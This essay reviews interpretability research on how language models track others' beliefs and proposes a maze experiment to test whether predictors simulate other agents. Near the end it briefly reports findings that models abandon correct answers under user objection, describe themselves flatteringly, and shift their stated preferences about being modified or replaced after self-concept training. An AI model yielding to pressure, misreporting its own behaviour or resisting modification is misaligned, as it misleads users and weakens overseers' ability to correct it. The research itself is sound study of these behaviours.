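Earlier studies used probes to look for beliefs inside the network. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained them on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The probes could identify both what a story's main character believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, pushing the network's activity in the directions the probes had found also changed the network's answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. But irrelevant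 changes to the prompt disturbed the information about the character's beliefs much more than that about the observer's. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar information in a model that takes video as input.

So the networks hold information about beliefs, and it affects what they say, but these studies don't show how the networks obtained it.

### Noor the barista

In *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind*, Aoki and Kawahara (2025) reasoned that if a model simulates a character, its internal state when reading about the character should contain the state it would have in the character's situation. They tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on false-belief stories from the BigToM collection. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. The model must then answer which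 milk Noor believes is in the pitcher. The experiment has five steps.

1. Another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrites the story. It removes the swap, which Noor doesn't know about, and changes "Noor" to "you", so the model has to say what "you" believe. In another version, "you" see the coworker swap the milk, so the right answer is almond milk.
2. The researchers run the model on each text and record its internal state at the last word, in one chosen layer. For the "you" versions, they average two runs with the answer options in opposite orders, so that the state doesn't record whether the answer was "a" or "b".
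3. They fit a linear map, W, that turns the state for Noor into the state for the "you" who knows only what Noor knows.
4. While the model answers the question about Noor, they change its state so that W maps it closer to the state for the "you" who saw the swap.
5. They check whether the answer flips from oat milk to almond milk.

Removing what Noor doesn't know resembles the first stage of the SimToM prompts, which *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) traces to Gordon's simulation theory. Here, though, the model still reads the original story when it answers questions about Noor, and the researchers change only its internal state.

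The new state in step 4 is the x that minimises

‖Wx − ỹ‖² + α‖x − x₀‖²

Here x₀ is the model's actual state as it answers about Noor, and ỹ is its state for the "you" who saw the swap. The first term pulls the mapped state towards ỹ, and the second penalises departure from x₀, with α setting the strength of the penalty. As a made-up example with single numbers in place of long lists, suppose W is 2, x₀ is 1 and ỹ is 4. With α = 1, the new state is 1.8, which W maps to 3.6. With α = 4, it is 1.5, which W maps to 3. In the experiment, a very small α changed the state so drastically that the model's output had nothing to do with the options, while a very large α left the answer unchanged.

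Because W is imperfect, the disturbance alone could flip some answers. Aoki and Kawahara therefore ran a control in which they moved the state towards the "you" who knows only what Noor knows, which should leave the answer at oat milk. The net effect is the share of answers that flip to almond milk in the main experiment minus the share that flip in the control. For example, if 12 of 40 answers flipped in the main experiment and 3 of 40 in the control, the net effect would be 9/40, or about 0.23.

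If the models relied entirely on the "you" state to answer questions about Noor, the net effect would ideally be 1. The highest net effects were 0.23 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen, both in layer 75 of 80. Aoki and Kawahara conclude that these models may attribute beliefs partly through simulation and may also use other methods, such as heuristics.

Those figures are less impressive than they look. Llama had answered 198 of the 200 original questions correctly and Qwen 196, and the researchers used four-fifths of these to fit W, which left about 40 for the test. A net effect of 0.23 is therefore a difference of about nine stories, and 0.20 is a difference of eight. Each figure is also the best result from 176 settings (16 layers and 11 values of α), and the best of so many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. At some settings the net effect was as low as −0.10 for Llama and −0.12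 for Qwen, so the control flipped four or five more answers than the main experiment did. A real effect in that direction would make little sense, so differences of this size probably arise by chance.

Chance may not fully explain these results, since both models peaked in the same layer, and Qwen's net effect there was between 0.15 and 0.20 at four neighbouring values of α. But all the results come from the same 40 or so stories. Repeating the best setting on new stories would give a fairer estimate.

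### A change of perspective or a change of answer

If the effect is real, the intervention may have made the model treat Noor as someone who saw the swap. But it moves the model towards a state in which the right answer is almond milk, so it may only have replaced "oat milk" with "almond milk" shortly before the model answered. Averaging over the order of the options makes it unlikely that the intervention inserted the letter of an answer, but the state could still carry the answer's content. The control can't detect this, because its target state contains "oat milk", which the model was going to answer anyway.

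The map W has a similar weakness. The researchers fitted it to stories in which Noor and "you" believe the same thing, so it could link the two states through their shared answer. It also has thousands of rows and columns but was fitted to only about 160 pairs of states, so a close fit to those pairs would mean little.

Two more controls would help. GPT-4o mini could replace "Noor" with "Maria" instead of with "you" and leave everything else the same. If moving Noor's state towards Maria's flipped just as many answers, the effect would not depend on the model's own viewpoint. The researchers could also take the target state from a text that has no characters and just says the pitcher contains almond milk.

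As with the questions about gambles, "you" may refer to another character, in which case the experiment would compare two characters rather than a character and a self.

### How a model keeps track of beliefs

A model could also answer the question about Noor by keeping a record of who did what and who saw it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found such a mechanism in Llama-3-70B. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other has done. The model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup.

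As the model processes the story, it gives each character, container and drink a tag that records whether it came first or second. Prakash and colleagues call these tags *ordering IDs*. The model copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the place in the text where "coffee" appears. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model also copies their tags to the end of the prompt, then uses attention to find the drink with matching tags.

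The researchers call this a *lookback*. It works like a cloakroom ticket, where one half stays with the coat and the owner keeps the other. The model needs two lookbacks to answer. In the *binding lookback*, it matches the tags for Carla and the cup and retrieves a tag meaning "second drink". In the *answer lookback*, it uses that tag to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers copied internal states from one story into another. Their slides, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, give a second story in which Carla fills a cup with tea and then Bob fills a bottle with water. The model should output "tea" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup. The researchers replaced the model's state at the end of the original prompt with its state at the end of this one.

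Copying the state after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases of this kind, so by then the state contained the answer itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The lookback account predicts this because the copied state at that depth means only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. A simple association between Carla and coffee would not explain the answer "beer".

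Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the network tags that sentence too, and uses the tag to retrieve information about Carla when it answers a question about Bob. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what this information is. Their results are consistent with it being Carla's ordering ID, but they can't tell for certain because their stories have only two characters.

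The researchers found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and in stories from BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story. They studied only questions that the models answered correctly, and they instructed the models in the prompt to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. A model may work differently when a story is harder to follow or when it gets the answer wrong.

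This mechanism doesn't require the model to consider what it would believe in Carla's place. It could also explain Aoki and Kawahara's result. If the model records "you" in the same way as Noor, the two states will be similar, and a linear map between them may work without any simulation. The depth of the effect also fits this explanation. It was largest in layer 75 of Llama-3.1-70B, and in the closely related Llama-3-70B the answer was already present by layer 56. Smaller effects of up to 0.18 appeared in layer 45, so answer content may not explain the whole effect, and the comparison is loose because the questions had different formats.

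*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) points to much earlier layers, concluding that models encode mental states mainly there. The researchers took activity from one copy of a model as it read a negotiation and inserted it into a second copy, which had to say what the negotiators believed, wanted or intended. With Llama-3-8B, the second copy was right about one negotiator's beliefs 25.0% of the time when the activity came from layer 2, and 8.9% when it came from layer 24. But activity from an early layer is still close to the original text, so the second copy may have worked out the beliefs itself. Accuracy was almost the same with activity from layer 0, which suggests that little of the inference had taken place in the first copy.

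### Beliefs and paintings

Lookbacks explain how a model finds the right drink for Carla, but the model must also keep what she believes separate from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

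They used a method called *distributed alignment search* to look for small parts of the network's activity that control the answer. Without changing the model's connections, the method searches for the few directions in its activity that best change the answer in the intended way when copied from its activity on another text. They found two such parts, in different places. The *value slot* stores the colour. The *router* acts where the model processes the question and selects which colour it will output.

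The router, not the value slot, controls whether a colour is treated as a belief or a fact. Value-slot directions that the researchers had found using questions about Anna's belief kept 89–95% of their effect on questions about reality in the main comparisons. In one test, the researchers copied a router state from a text about someone's belief that a different object had a different colour. The model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the colour from the other text. When the researchers removed the belief router's directions from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

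In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers asked whether a model uses this router only for beliefs. A flower can be red in reality but purple in a portrait, a memory, someone's belief, or a sentence beginning "if things were different". These contexts differ in their logic, but the linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that language builds them all in the same way, as what he called mental spaces.

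To find out whether models do so too, Steele and colleagues found router directions for one kind of context and used them on the others. They measured success with a transfer index:

transfer index = (effect on other contexts − effect of random directions) / (effect on the original context − effect of random directions)

If the directions change every answer in the original context and 83% in the others, while random directions change 37%, the index is (83 − 37)/(100 − 37), or 0.73. An index of 0 would mean the directions work no better than random ones in other contexts, and an index of 1 would mean they work as well there as in the original. The average index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.7 or more would count as a shared mechanism, so Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B only just passed.

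The models seem to use largely the same mechanism to select the colour of a flower in a painting and in someone's mind. Beliefs did not stand out from the other contexts, though paintings did to some extent, because directions found with paintings transferred less well.

These three models are small, and the texts state each belief outright. Inferring a belief from what someone has seen is harder. In the companion paper, Qwen2.5-3B couldn't do this reliably, because its accuracy depended heavily on the order of events, but models with about 7 billion parameters could. In that paper's texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief 99% of the time. It stored the inferred belief in much the same value slot as a belief stated in the text.

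Selection by a router may also explain how models handle beliefs about beliefs. Steele and colleagues found that one model handled a nested belief using the ordinary value slot and a new router. If other models do the same, they could answer questions about nested beliefs by selecting from a longer list of contexts, without simulating one mind inside another.

### Belief heads

Wang, Fang and colleagues looked for individual attention heads that matter for beliefs. Their *Mechanist* (2026) is a system of AI agents that plans, runs and checks experiments on other models after a person gives it a topic. In one example, the model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model then has to say either where James believes the final is or where it really is.

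In Pythia-1B, setting the output of one head in layer 4 to zero cut accuracy on questions about the character's belief from 86% to 34%, but left accuracy on the factual questions at 71%. Setting three other heads to zero cut factual accuracy from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. The model's general ability to predict text barely changed in either case, and removing random heads had little effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends such controls and testing the heads on data not used to choose them.

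Wang and colleagues compare the model's two kinds of mistake to errors in people. If it outputs that James believes the final is in New Jersey, the location stored in the model has overridden his belief, as in egocentric error. If it outputs that the final really is in Los Angeles, his belief has overridden the stored location. Amplifying the appropriate heads reduced these mistakes, with a net gain of 15.3 percentage points for Pythia-410M, 8.8 for Pythia-1B and 3.5 for Pythia-2.8B.

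If the model used its own facts to work out what James believes, damaging the heads that supply those facts should make it worse at both tasks. Instead, it became perfect at reporting his belief. This counts against simulation in these prompts, but there was little to simulate, because the prompt states what James believes. The head in layer 4 may just help the model repeat a place that the prompt mentions. If the model always repeated "Los Angeles" without the three factual heads, it would be right about James and wrong about the final, which is close to what happened.

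Results from training give some support to this simpler explanation. Pythia-1B became good at reporting stated beliefs within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, while its ability to answer according to the facts developed later and more slowly. A model that was only learning to repeat words from the prompt could show the same early success.

### From belief to action

A painting does not perceive or decide anything, so there is nothing in it to simulate. If a model selects what Anna believes the same way it selects what a painting shows, that selection is not simulation. A model could therefore pass many false-belief tests without simulating anyone, as ToMnet did.

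But tracking a belief may be only the first part of a simulation. Simulation and a separate model of the target can both start from the same record of what the target knows. In a language model, the value slot and router could supply the pretend belief, and the model's own decision-making could then work out what someone with that belief would do.

The link between beliefs and hypotheticals even fits a simulationist account, because to simulate Noor, a model has to work out what it would do if the pitcher contained oat milk. In all three of the small models, router directions transferred slightly better between belief and hypothetical contexts than between different kinds of context in general. A model that handles beliefs and hypotheticals in the same way could pass a character's belief straight to a process that reasons about hypothetical situations. This makes simulation easier to build,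 but it is not evidence that any model simulates other agents.

The interventions on stated and inferred beliefs tested only the model's answers about what a character believed. Steele and colleagues state that their texts do not test whether a model can predict actions from beliefs. In Noor's story, such a test would require the model to predict whether she will serve the milk to the customer, who asked for oat milk.

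Such a prediction may not follow from the belief the model reports. *CoSToM* describes a model that correctly reports that its negotiating partner wants firewood but then offers him water. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* found a possible reason inside the network. Qwen2.5-3B was given a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. Intervening on one set of directions inside the network changed the colour the model reported every time, but never changed the recipient it named. Intervening on another set changed the recipient every time and the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

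If beliefs work the same way, an intervention could make a model say that Noor thinks the pitcher contains almond milk without changing its prediction that she will serve it to the customer who asked for oat.

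## An experiment that could separate simulation from its rivals

Interventions on reported beliefs don't show how a model predicts actions, and studies of whole language models compare predictors that differ in many ways at once. The experiment proposed here avoids both problems. It is a new design built from published methods, and its numbers are suggestions. It uses many small networks that make different choices themselves but were trained on exactly the same observations of the same targets. If two networks make different predictions about a target, the difference can't come from their observations of it.

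### The game and the targets

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe a suitable game. An agent walks through a maze with five exits, each worth a different reward. Before each step, it searches the positions it could reach within a fixed number of moves, its look-ahead. It gives each possible first move a value, Q, equal to that of the best position the move could lead to, judging positions by the distance and reward of the exits. It then chooses with probabilities that rise with those values:

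P(move) ∝ e^Q(move)

The agents in the paper look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The rewards determine an agent's goal and the look-ahead determines how much it computes, so researchers can set the two separately.

Many models of imperfect decisions treat a less capable agent as one that makes more random mistakes. Such a model can't describe an agent that heads for its favourite exit when the route is easy to find, but settles for another when the route to its favourite is just as long but harder to find. Jacob and colleagues fitted several models to the maze agents' behaviour. The one that inferred each agent's look-ahead predicted 44% of moves correctly. A model based on random mistakes predicted 20%, and one that assumed every agent looks 20 moves ahead predicted 16%. Guessing among four directions should be right 25% of the time, so the ranking is more informative than the scores. The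 ranking suggests that a predictor will make many errors if it assumes the wrong look-ahead.

To vary look-ahead and divergence independently, researchers can generate several hundred targets and use the actual choices of each predictor and target to calculate the divergence between them. They can then select equal numbers of predictor–target pairs for each cell of a grid with five look-aheads and four levels of divergence, say 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 nat. Some predictors must be far-sighted to fill the cells that combine a far-sighted target with low divergence.

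The targets also need habits, such as a reluctance to turn corners. If they differed only in which exit they wanted, the experiment would fail to detect simulation, as would the coin game with partners of different colours.

### Training and testing the predictors

The experiment has six steps.

1. Researchers build the targets and freeze them before any predictor meets them, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did with the partners in Overcooked.
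2. They train fifty recurrent networks to walk through mazes. Each network earns different rewards at the exits and pays different small penalties for turning, so each develops its own policy. The researchers measure this policy by letting the network play.
3. They train all fifty to predict the targets' next moves from identical recordings. One input tells the network whether to choose for itself or predict a target, and another supplies the target's earlier games.
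4. They test the predictions on new mazes and new targets.
5. They change how each network chooses, without showing it any more targets, and repeat the test.
6. They change the recordings of one target and check whether the network's own choices change.

Adding mazes can't make up for having too few predictors, because the influence of a predictor's own policy shows up mainly as a difference between predictors. Fifty predictors would match a general recommendation for the number of groups in this kind of analysis, which *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* (Steinebach, Stein and Schnell, 2025) cites for its sample of 51 couples.

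This training neither forces a network to simulate nor prevents it from doing so. But a network that sees thousands of games by each target gains little from using its own choices to predict the target's. Researchers should therefore vary the number of recorded games, perhaps from none to a hundred per target, and expect the strongest signs of simulation when there are few.

### Measuring the direction of error

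Suppose that at one junction, network A would turn left with probability 0.9 and network B with probability 0.1. The average target turns left with probability 0.5, and the target they are predicting does so with probability 0.6. If both networks simulate, starting from their own probabilities and correcting halfway toward 0.6, A predicts 0.75 and B predicts 0.35. If they start from the average target instead, both predict 0.55.

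A regression can extend this comparison to all the networks, targets and junctions:

prediction = b₀ + b_self × (own − average) + b_target × (target − average) + b_average × average + residual

Each term is the probability of one move at one junction. "Own" is what the predictor would do there, "target" is what the target does, and "average" is what the targets do on average. If the predictor simulates with a correction of strength c, b_self should be 1 − c, b_target should be c and b_average should be 1. If it starts from the average target, b_self should be 0, and b_target and b_average should stay the same. For network A, the equation gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.75, as before.

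The equation combines two methods from research on people. Steinebach and colleagues asked couples to rate their own and each other's feelings while texting. They regressed each person's judgement of their partner on the partner's actual feelings and the judge's own, and found that both predicted it. Their model has no term for how people feel on average. That term comes from *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, which includes the average profile as a separate predictor.

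In the lowest-divergence cells, the predictor and the target behave almost identically, so the regression can't separate b_self from b_target. The useful estimates will come from the other cells. Fitting each of those cells separately would also show whether correction grows with divergence.

Researchers could run a second regression on the probability of the best move alone, to check whether networks overestimate how well all targets play. *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* centres every score on the partners' actual emotion, so the intercept measures general over- or underestimation. The same centring would separate a general tendency to predict competent play from a tendency to project the network's own choices onto other agents.

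### Measuring computation and internal overlap

Prediction error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each prediction from the target's policy. To also measure computation, researchers can let the networks vary how many times they repeat their internal steps before answering, with a small penalty for each repetition. A step-by-step simulator should use more repetitions for far-sighted targets.

A simulator that doesn't yet know how far a target looks ahead could use the same amount of computation for every target. A search that looks 20 moves ahead produces the results for 1, 2, 5 and 10 moves along the way, and Jacob and colleagues use this property to test every look-ahead with only the computation needed for the longest. The simulator could do the same. Researchers should therefore measure computation only after the network has seen enough of a target to judge its look-ahead.

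Internal overlap is harder to measure. Kuhn and colleagues point out that methods for increasing the overlap between a model's representations of itself and of others depend on identifying those representations correctly. Here, researchers can start with activity that has been shown to control the network's own choices. They can use distributed alignment search, which Steele and colleagues applied to beliefs, to find the directions in the network's activity that determine which exit it heads for, then change activity in those directions while the network is predicting what a target will do.

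Suppose the change redirects 80% of the network's own choices and 60% of its predictions, while changes in random directions redirect 10% of each. The transfer index is then (60 − 10)/(80 − 10), or about 0.71. A network that uses unrelated mechanisms to choose and to predict should have an index near 0.

### Changing the predictor's choices

For the main test, researchers take a network that turns left half the time at some junction and make three copies. They retrain the first copy to turn left with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. They give the third the same amount of training on its existing policy. None of this training includes a target.

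If the original network simulated with c = 0.5, it predicted 0.55 for the target in the earlier example. The first copy should now predict 0.75, the second 0.35, and the third still 0.55. General damage from retraining would tend to affect the first two copies' predictions in the same way instead of moving them in opposite directions.

The new policies should come from other maze agents rather than random moves. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on another model's answers for a similar reason, to keep its changed behaviour sensible and about as complex as before. They also checked that more predictable behaviour after training did not explain their results. Researchers can do the same in the maze by comparing junctions where the choices are equally random before and after retraining.

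The researchers should change the copies' habits as well as the exits they are retrained to seek, because a simulator may already replace its own goals with the target's. In a separate test, they should block the activity through which distant parts of the maze affect the network's own choice. A simulator should then fail to predict far-sighted targets.

In the reverse intervention, researchers replace one target's recordings with games in which it turns the other way. The network's predictions for that target should change while its own choices stay the same. If its own choices change too, the network may be imitating what it watches, and a correlation between choosing and predicting would no longer show which influences the other.

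The known simulators and non-simulators go through the same tests. The self-other model from the coin game, rebuilt for the maze, is the positive control, and the policy with a second network is the negative control. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to give the probability of each of several labelled intentions, such as picking up an onion in Overcooked. A maze version could output the target's likely exit, which would make it a fairer second network because it would supply a goal in the same form as the simulator does. For partial correction, researchers can mix the two controls' predictions with c set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

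### Ruling out the remaining explanations

A network could do well by memorizing mazes or targets from its training. Binder and colleagues trained their models on six sets of prompts and tested them on six others, and they counted a result as a failure unless it beat the score from always giving the most common answer. The maze experiment can go further by generating the test mazes after training ends.

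Testing in new mazes doesn't rule out a behavioural rule, such as "agents take the wider corridor". To test for one, researchers can look for junctions where the visible cues are the same but a wall further on changes the best move. A stricter test repeats the blue fog test with ice, which never appears in the recordings. Half of the networks learn that they slide on ice, while for the other half it is like ordinary floor. If the two groups then make different predictions about the same target on ice, a rule learned from the recordings can't explain the difference.

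As with the fog, a separate model could still explain that result. The retrained copies address this possibility, because a separate model that contains information only about mazes and targets should make the same predictions in all three.

A subtler problem is that each network's training data also includes its own moves, so a separate model that learned from them would lean towards the network's own policy. Binder and colleagues count a model's report of a fact as introspection only if a second model with the same training data can't report that fact. Their definition suggests a control. For each predictor, researchers can train an observer that never plays but receives all the data the predictor was trained on, including a recording of the predictor's own moves. If the observer's predictions lean towards the predictor's policy just as strongly, the data are enough to explain the lean.

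Choosing and predicting may also use the same connections, so that retraining one disturbs the other. Opposite retraining helps with this problem, as does the demanding negative control, the policy network with an extra prediction output. Changing the network's activity directly is better still, because it leaves the connections unchanged.

The hardest rival explanation to exclude is that choosing and predicting share only general-purpose components. Both require a map of the maze, so damage to the map would impair both. Like the router that serves both beliefs and paintings, a shared component may have nothing to do with agents. The networks should therefore learn a third task, predicting where a ball rolling down a sloping floor will leave the maze. The ball has a future path but makes no decisions, so a component that the network also needs for this task is not specific to decision-making.

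A variant of Farrell and colleagues' method would be another way to test this. Researchers could train some networks only to choose and others only to predict the ball, freeze all but the final layers, and then teach both groups to predict targets. If the first group does no better than the second, learning to choose has given it nothing extra to reuse when predicting targets.

The experiment measures overlap by changing the network's activity, because a probe may find information that the network never uses. But a change in almost any direction can have some effect, and researchers who try many settings will find a large effect by luck. Steele and colleagues found that comparing one of their interventions with a single random direction was unreliable, so they compared it with 20 random directions of the same size, choosing the best strength for each in the same way as for the intervention.

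### What different results would mean

The outcomes in the table are hypothetical. The second column is for the copies with retrained choices, and the third is for direct changes to the activity that controls a network's own choices.

| Weight on own policy | Predictions after retraining | Predictions after changing activity | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | No shift | No shift | Separate model or behavioural rule; the ice test may separate them |
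| Above 0 | No shift | No shift | Separate model learned partly from the predictor's own behaviour |
| Above 0 | Shift with own choices | No shift | Stored theory, of oneself or of agents in general, that retraining also changed |
| Above 0 for habits, about 0 for goals | Shift with habits only | Shift; ball predictions unaffected | Simulation with the target's goals in place of the predictor's |
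| Above 0 | Shift with own choices | Shift; ball predictions unaffected | Simulation with partial correction |
| Above 0 | Shift with own choices | Shift; ball predictions change too | Shared general-purpose component; simulation neither shown nor excluded |
| Any | Known simulators and non-simulators give the same results | Same | The test doesn't work |

A network may also give different results in different parts of the grid. For example, it might simulate near-sighted targets and use a separate model for far-sighted ones, whose choices take too long to work out. Averaging over the whole grid would hide this difference.

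The conclusions rely on both behaviour and internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who look for mechanisms inside networks should make more use of behavioural signatures, such as characteristic patterns of breakdown. It also questions whether a network has one correct division into parts. Choosing and predicting may share machinery at one level of description but not at another, so researchers should decide before the experiment what they will count as the network's decision-making machinery. Otherwise, they could pick the description that suits the result.

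### How far causal evidence can go

Distributed alignment search looks for a map between a network's activity and the steps of a proposed procedure. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, one exists between any network and any procedure for the task the network performs. Finding a map without limiting its complexity therefore proves nothing, and an analyst could find simulation in a network that only has a separate model.

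They also show that such maps can be found in practice. One task was to complete a sentence in which one of two friends gives something to the other. With a complicated map, interventions on language models had the intended effect 100% of the time, even when the models were untrained and their connections were random. On a simpler task, the success rate with small random networks was over 80%. On the sentence task, linear maps, which can only stretch, rotate and add up activity, came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

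The obvious precautions are to allow only linear maps, as Steele and colleagues did, and to run the same search on untrained networks and on the non-simulating controls. Only the amount by which the tested network outscores those networks would count as evidence. Testing the map on new mazes also helps, because the proof shows that a map exists but not that it will work on inputs the researchers didn't use to find it.

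A linear map could miss overlap, because a network may store information in a form that such a map can't capture. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of this for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but cites one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The predictors in the maze would also be small recurrent networks, so failing to find overlap in them would be weaker evidence than failing to find it in a language model. The shifts after retraining would still count as evidence because they don't depend on any map.

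A detailed theory of oneself is a different kind of limit. A network might store a description of its own habits and consult it to predict others. Retraining its choices might then update the description, which would change its predictions too. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, show that this is a real possibility. They trained GPT-4o on choices that followed random preferences, for instance about the size and ceiling height of flats, without ever stating the preferences. The model could then report how much weight it gave each feature. Its stated and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.10 for the same model without this training.

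The experiment needs both kinds of intervention because a brief change to the activity behind a network's choices should leave a stored description unchanged. Even together, they can't distinguish simulation from a theory that the network also uses to make its own choices. Language models may partly work like that. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on descriptions of what they are, which changed the preferences they stated about being modified or replaced, even when the description contained no preferences or goals. The study did not test whether the models would act on those preferences, but it suggests that changing a model's theory of itself can also change its choices.

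### Testing a closed language model

With a closed model such as GPT-4o, outside researchers can't change the internal activity, build the predictor from scratch or check what its training data contained about other agents. They can still measure the model's choices and, if the company allows it, fine-tune the model.

Experimenters should measure a model's policy from what it does, not from what it says it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked language models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, including one of how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24 on average. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour at least as well, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted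 it better, at 0.35. The models also described their own behaviour more flatteringly than that of AI agents in general.

These comparisons can be reused when the target is someone else. Researchers can ask several models about the same target and check whether each one's errors lean towards its own measured choices more than towards those of the other models. This works only where the models choose differently. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

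1 − (r/m)²

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, and m is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. If r is 0.6 and m is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. On tests of which school subjects are hard, it was only about 0.04, so a search for projection there would have almost nothing to find.

To change the model's choices, researchers could adapt the method of Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on 5,000 examples, 50 from each of 100 imaginary agents. The preferences it learned correlated with the intended ones at 0.84. But each set of preferences belonged to a named character, such as Macbeth looking for a flat, so the training changed how the model played Macbeth and not necessarily what it would choose as the default assistant. A test of simulation should use examples that ask the assistant to choose for itself.

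Two copies of the model could learn opposite preferences, one giving quiet surroundings a weight of +60 and the other −60. Both would then see ten choices by the same stranger and predict his next ones. If their predictions imply weights for him that differ by 24, the copies have projected a fifth (24/120) of the difference between their own preferences onto him.

Fine-tuning can have broader effects, so the copies must differ only in the preference under study. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that models trained to believe they were unlovable expected only slightly worse treatment from others than models trained on other negative beliefs did. Training on any negative belief changed the models' trust in others. Comparing the models only with a model without this fine-tuning would have made the specific effect of believing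 they were unlovable look larger than it was. Researchers should also measure the copies' choices again after every round of training, since Blandfort and Pawar found that even training a model to predict its own behaviour changes that behaviour.

If the company doesn't allow fine-tuning, researchers can only compare different models or assign characters in the prompt, and neither method isolates the model's own decision-making. Even with fine-tuning, a positive result would show that the model's predictions follow its own preferences, but not whether it makes them by running its decision process again or by using what it has learned about itself.
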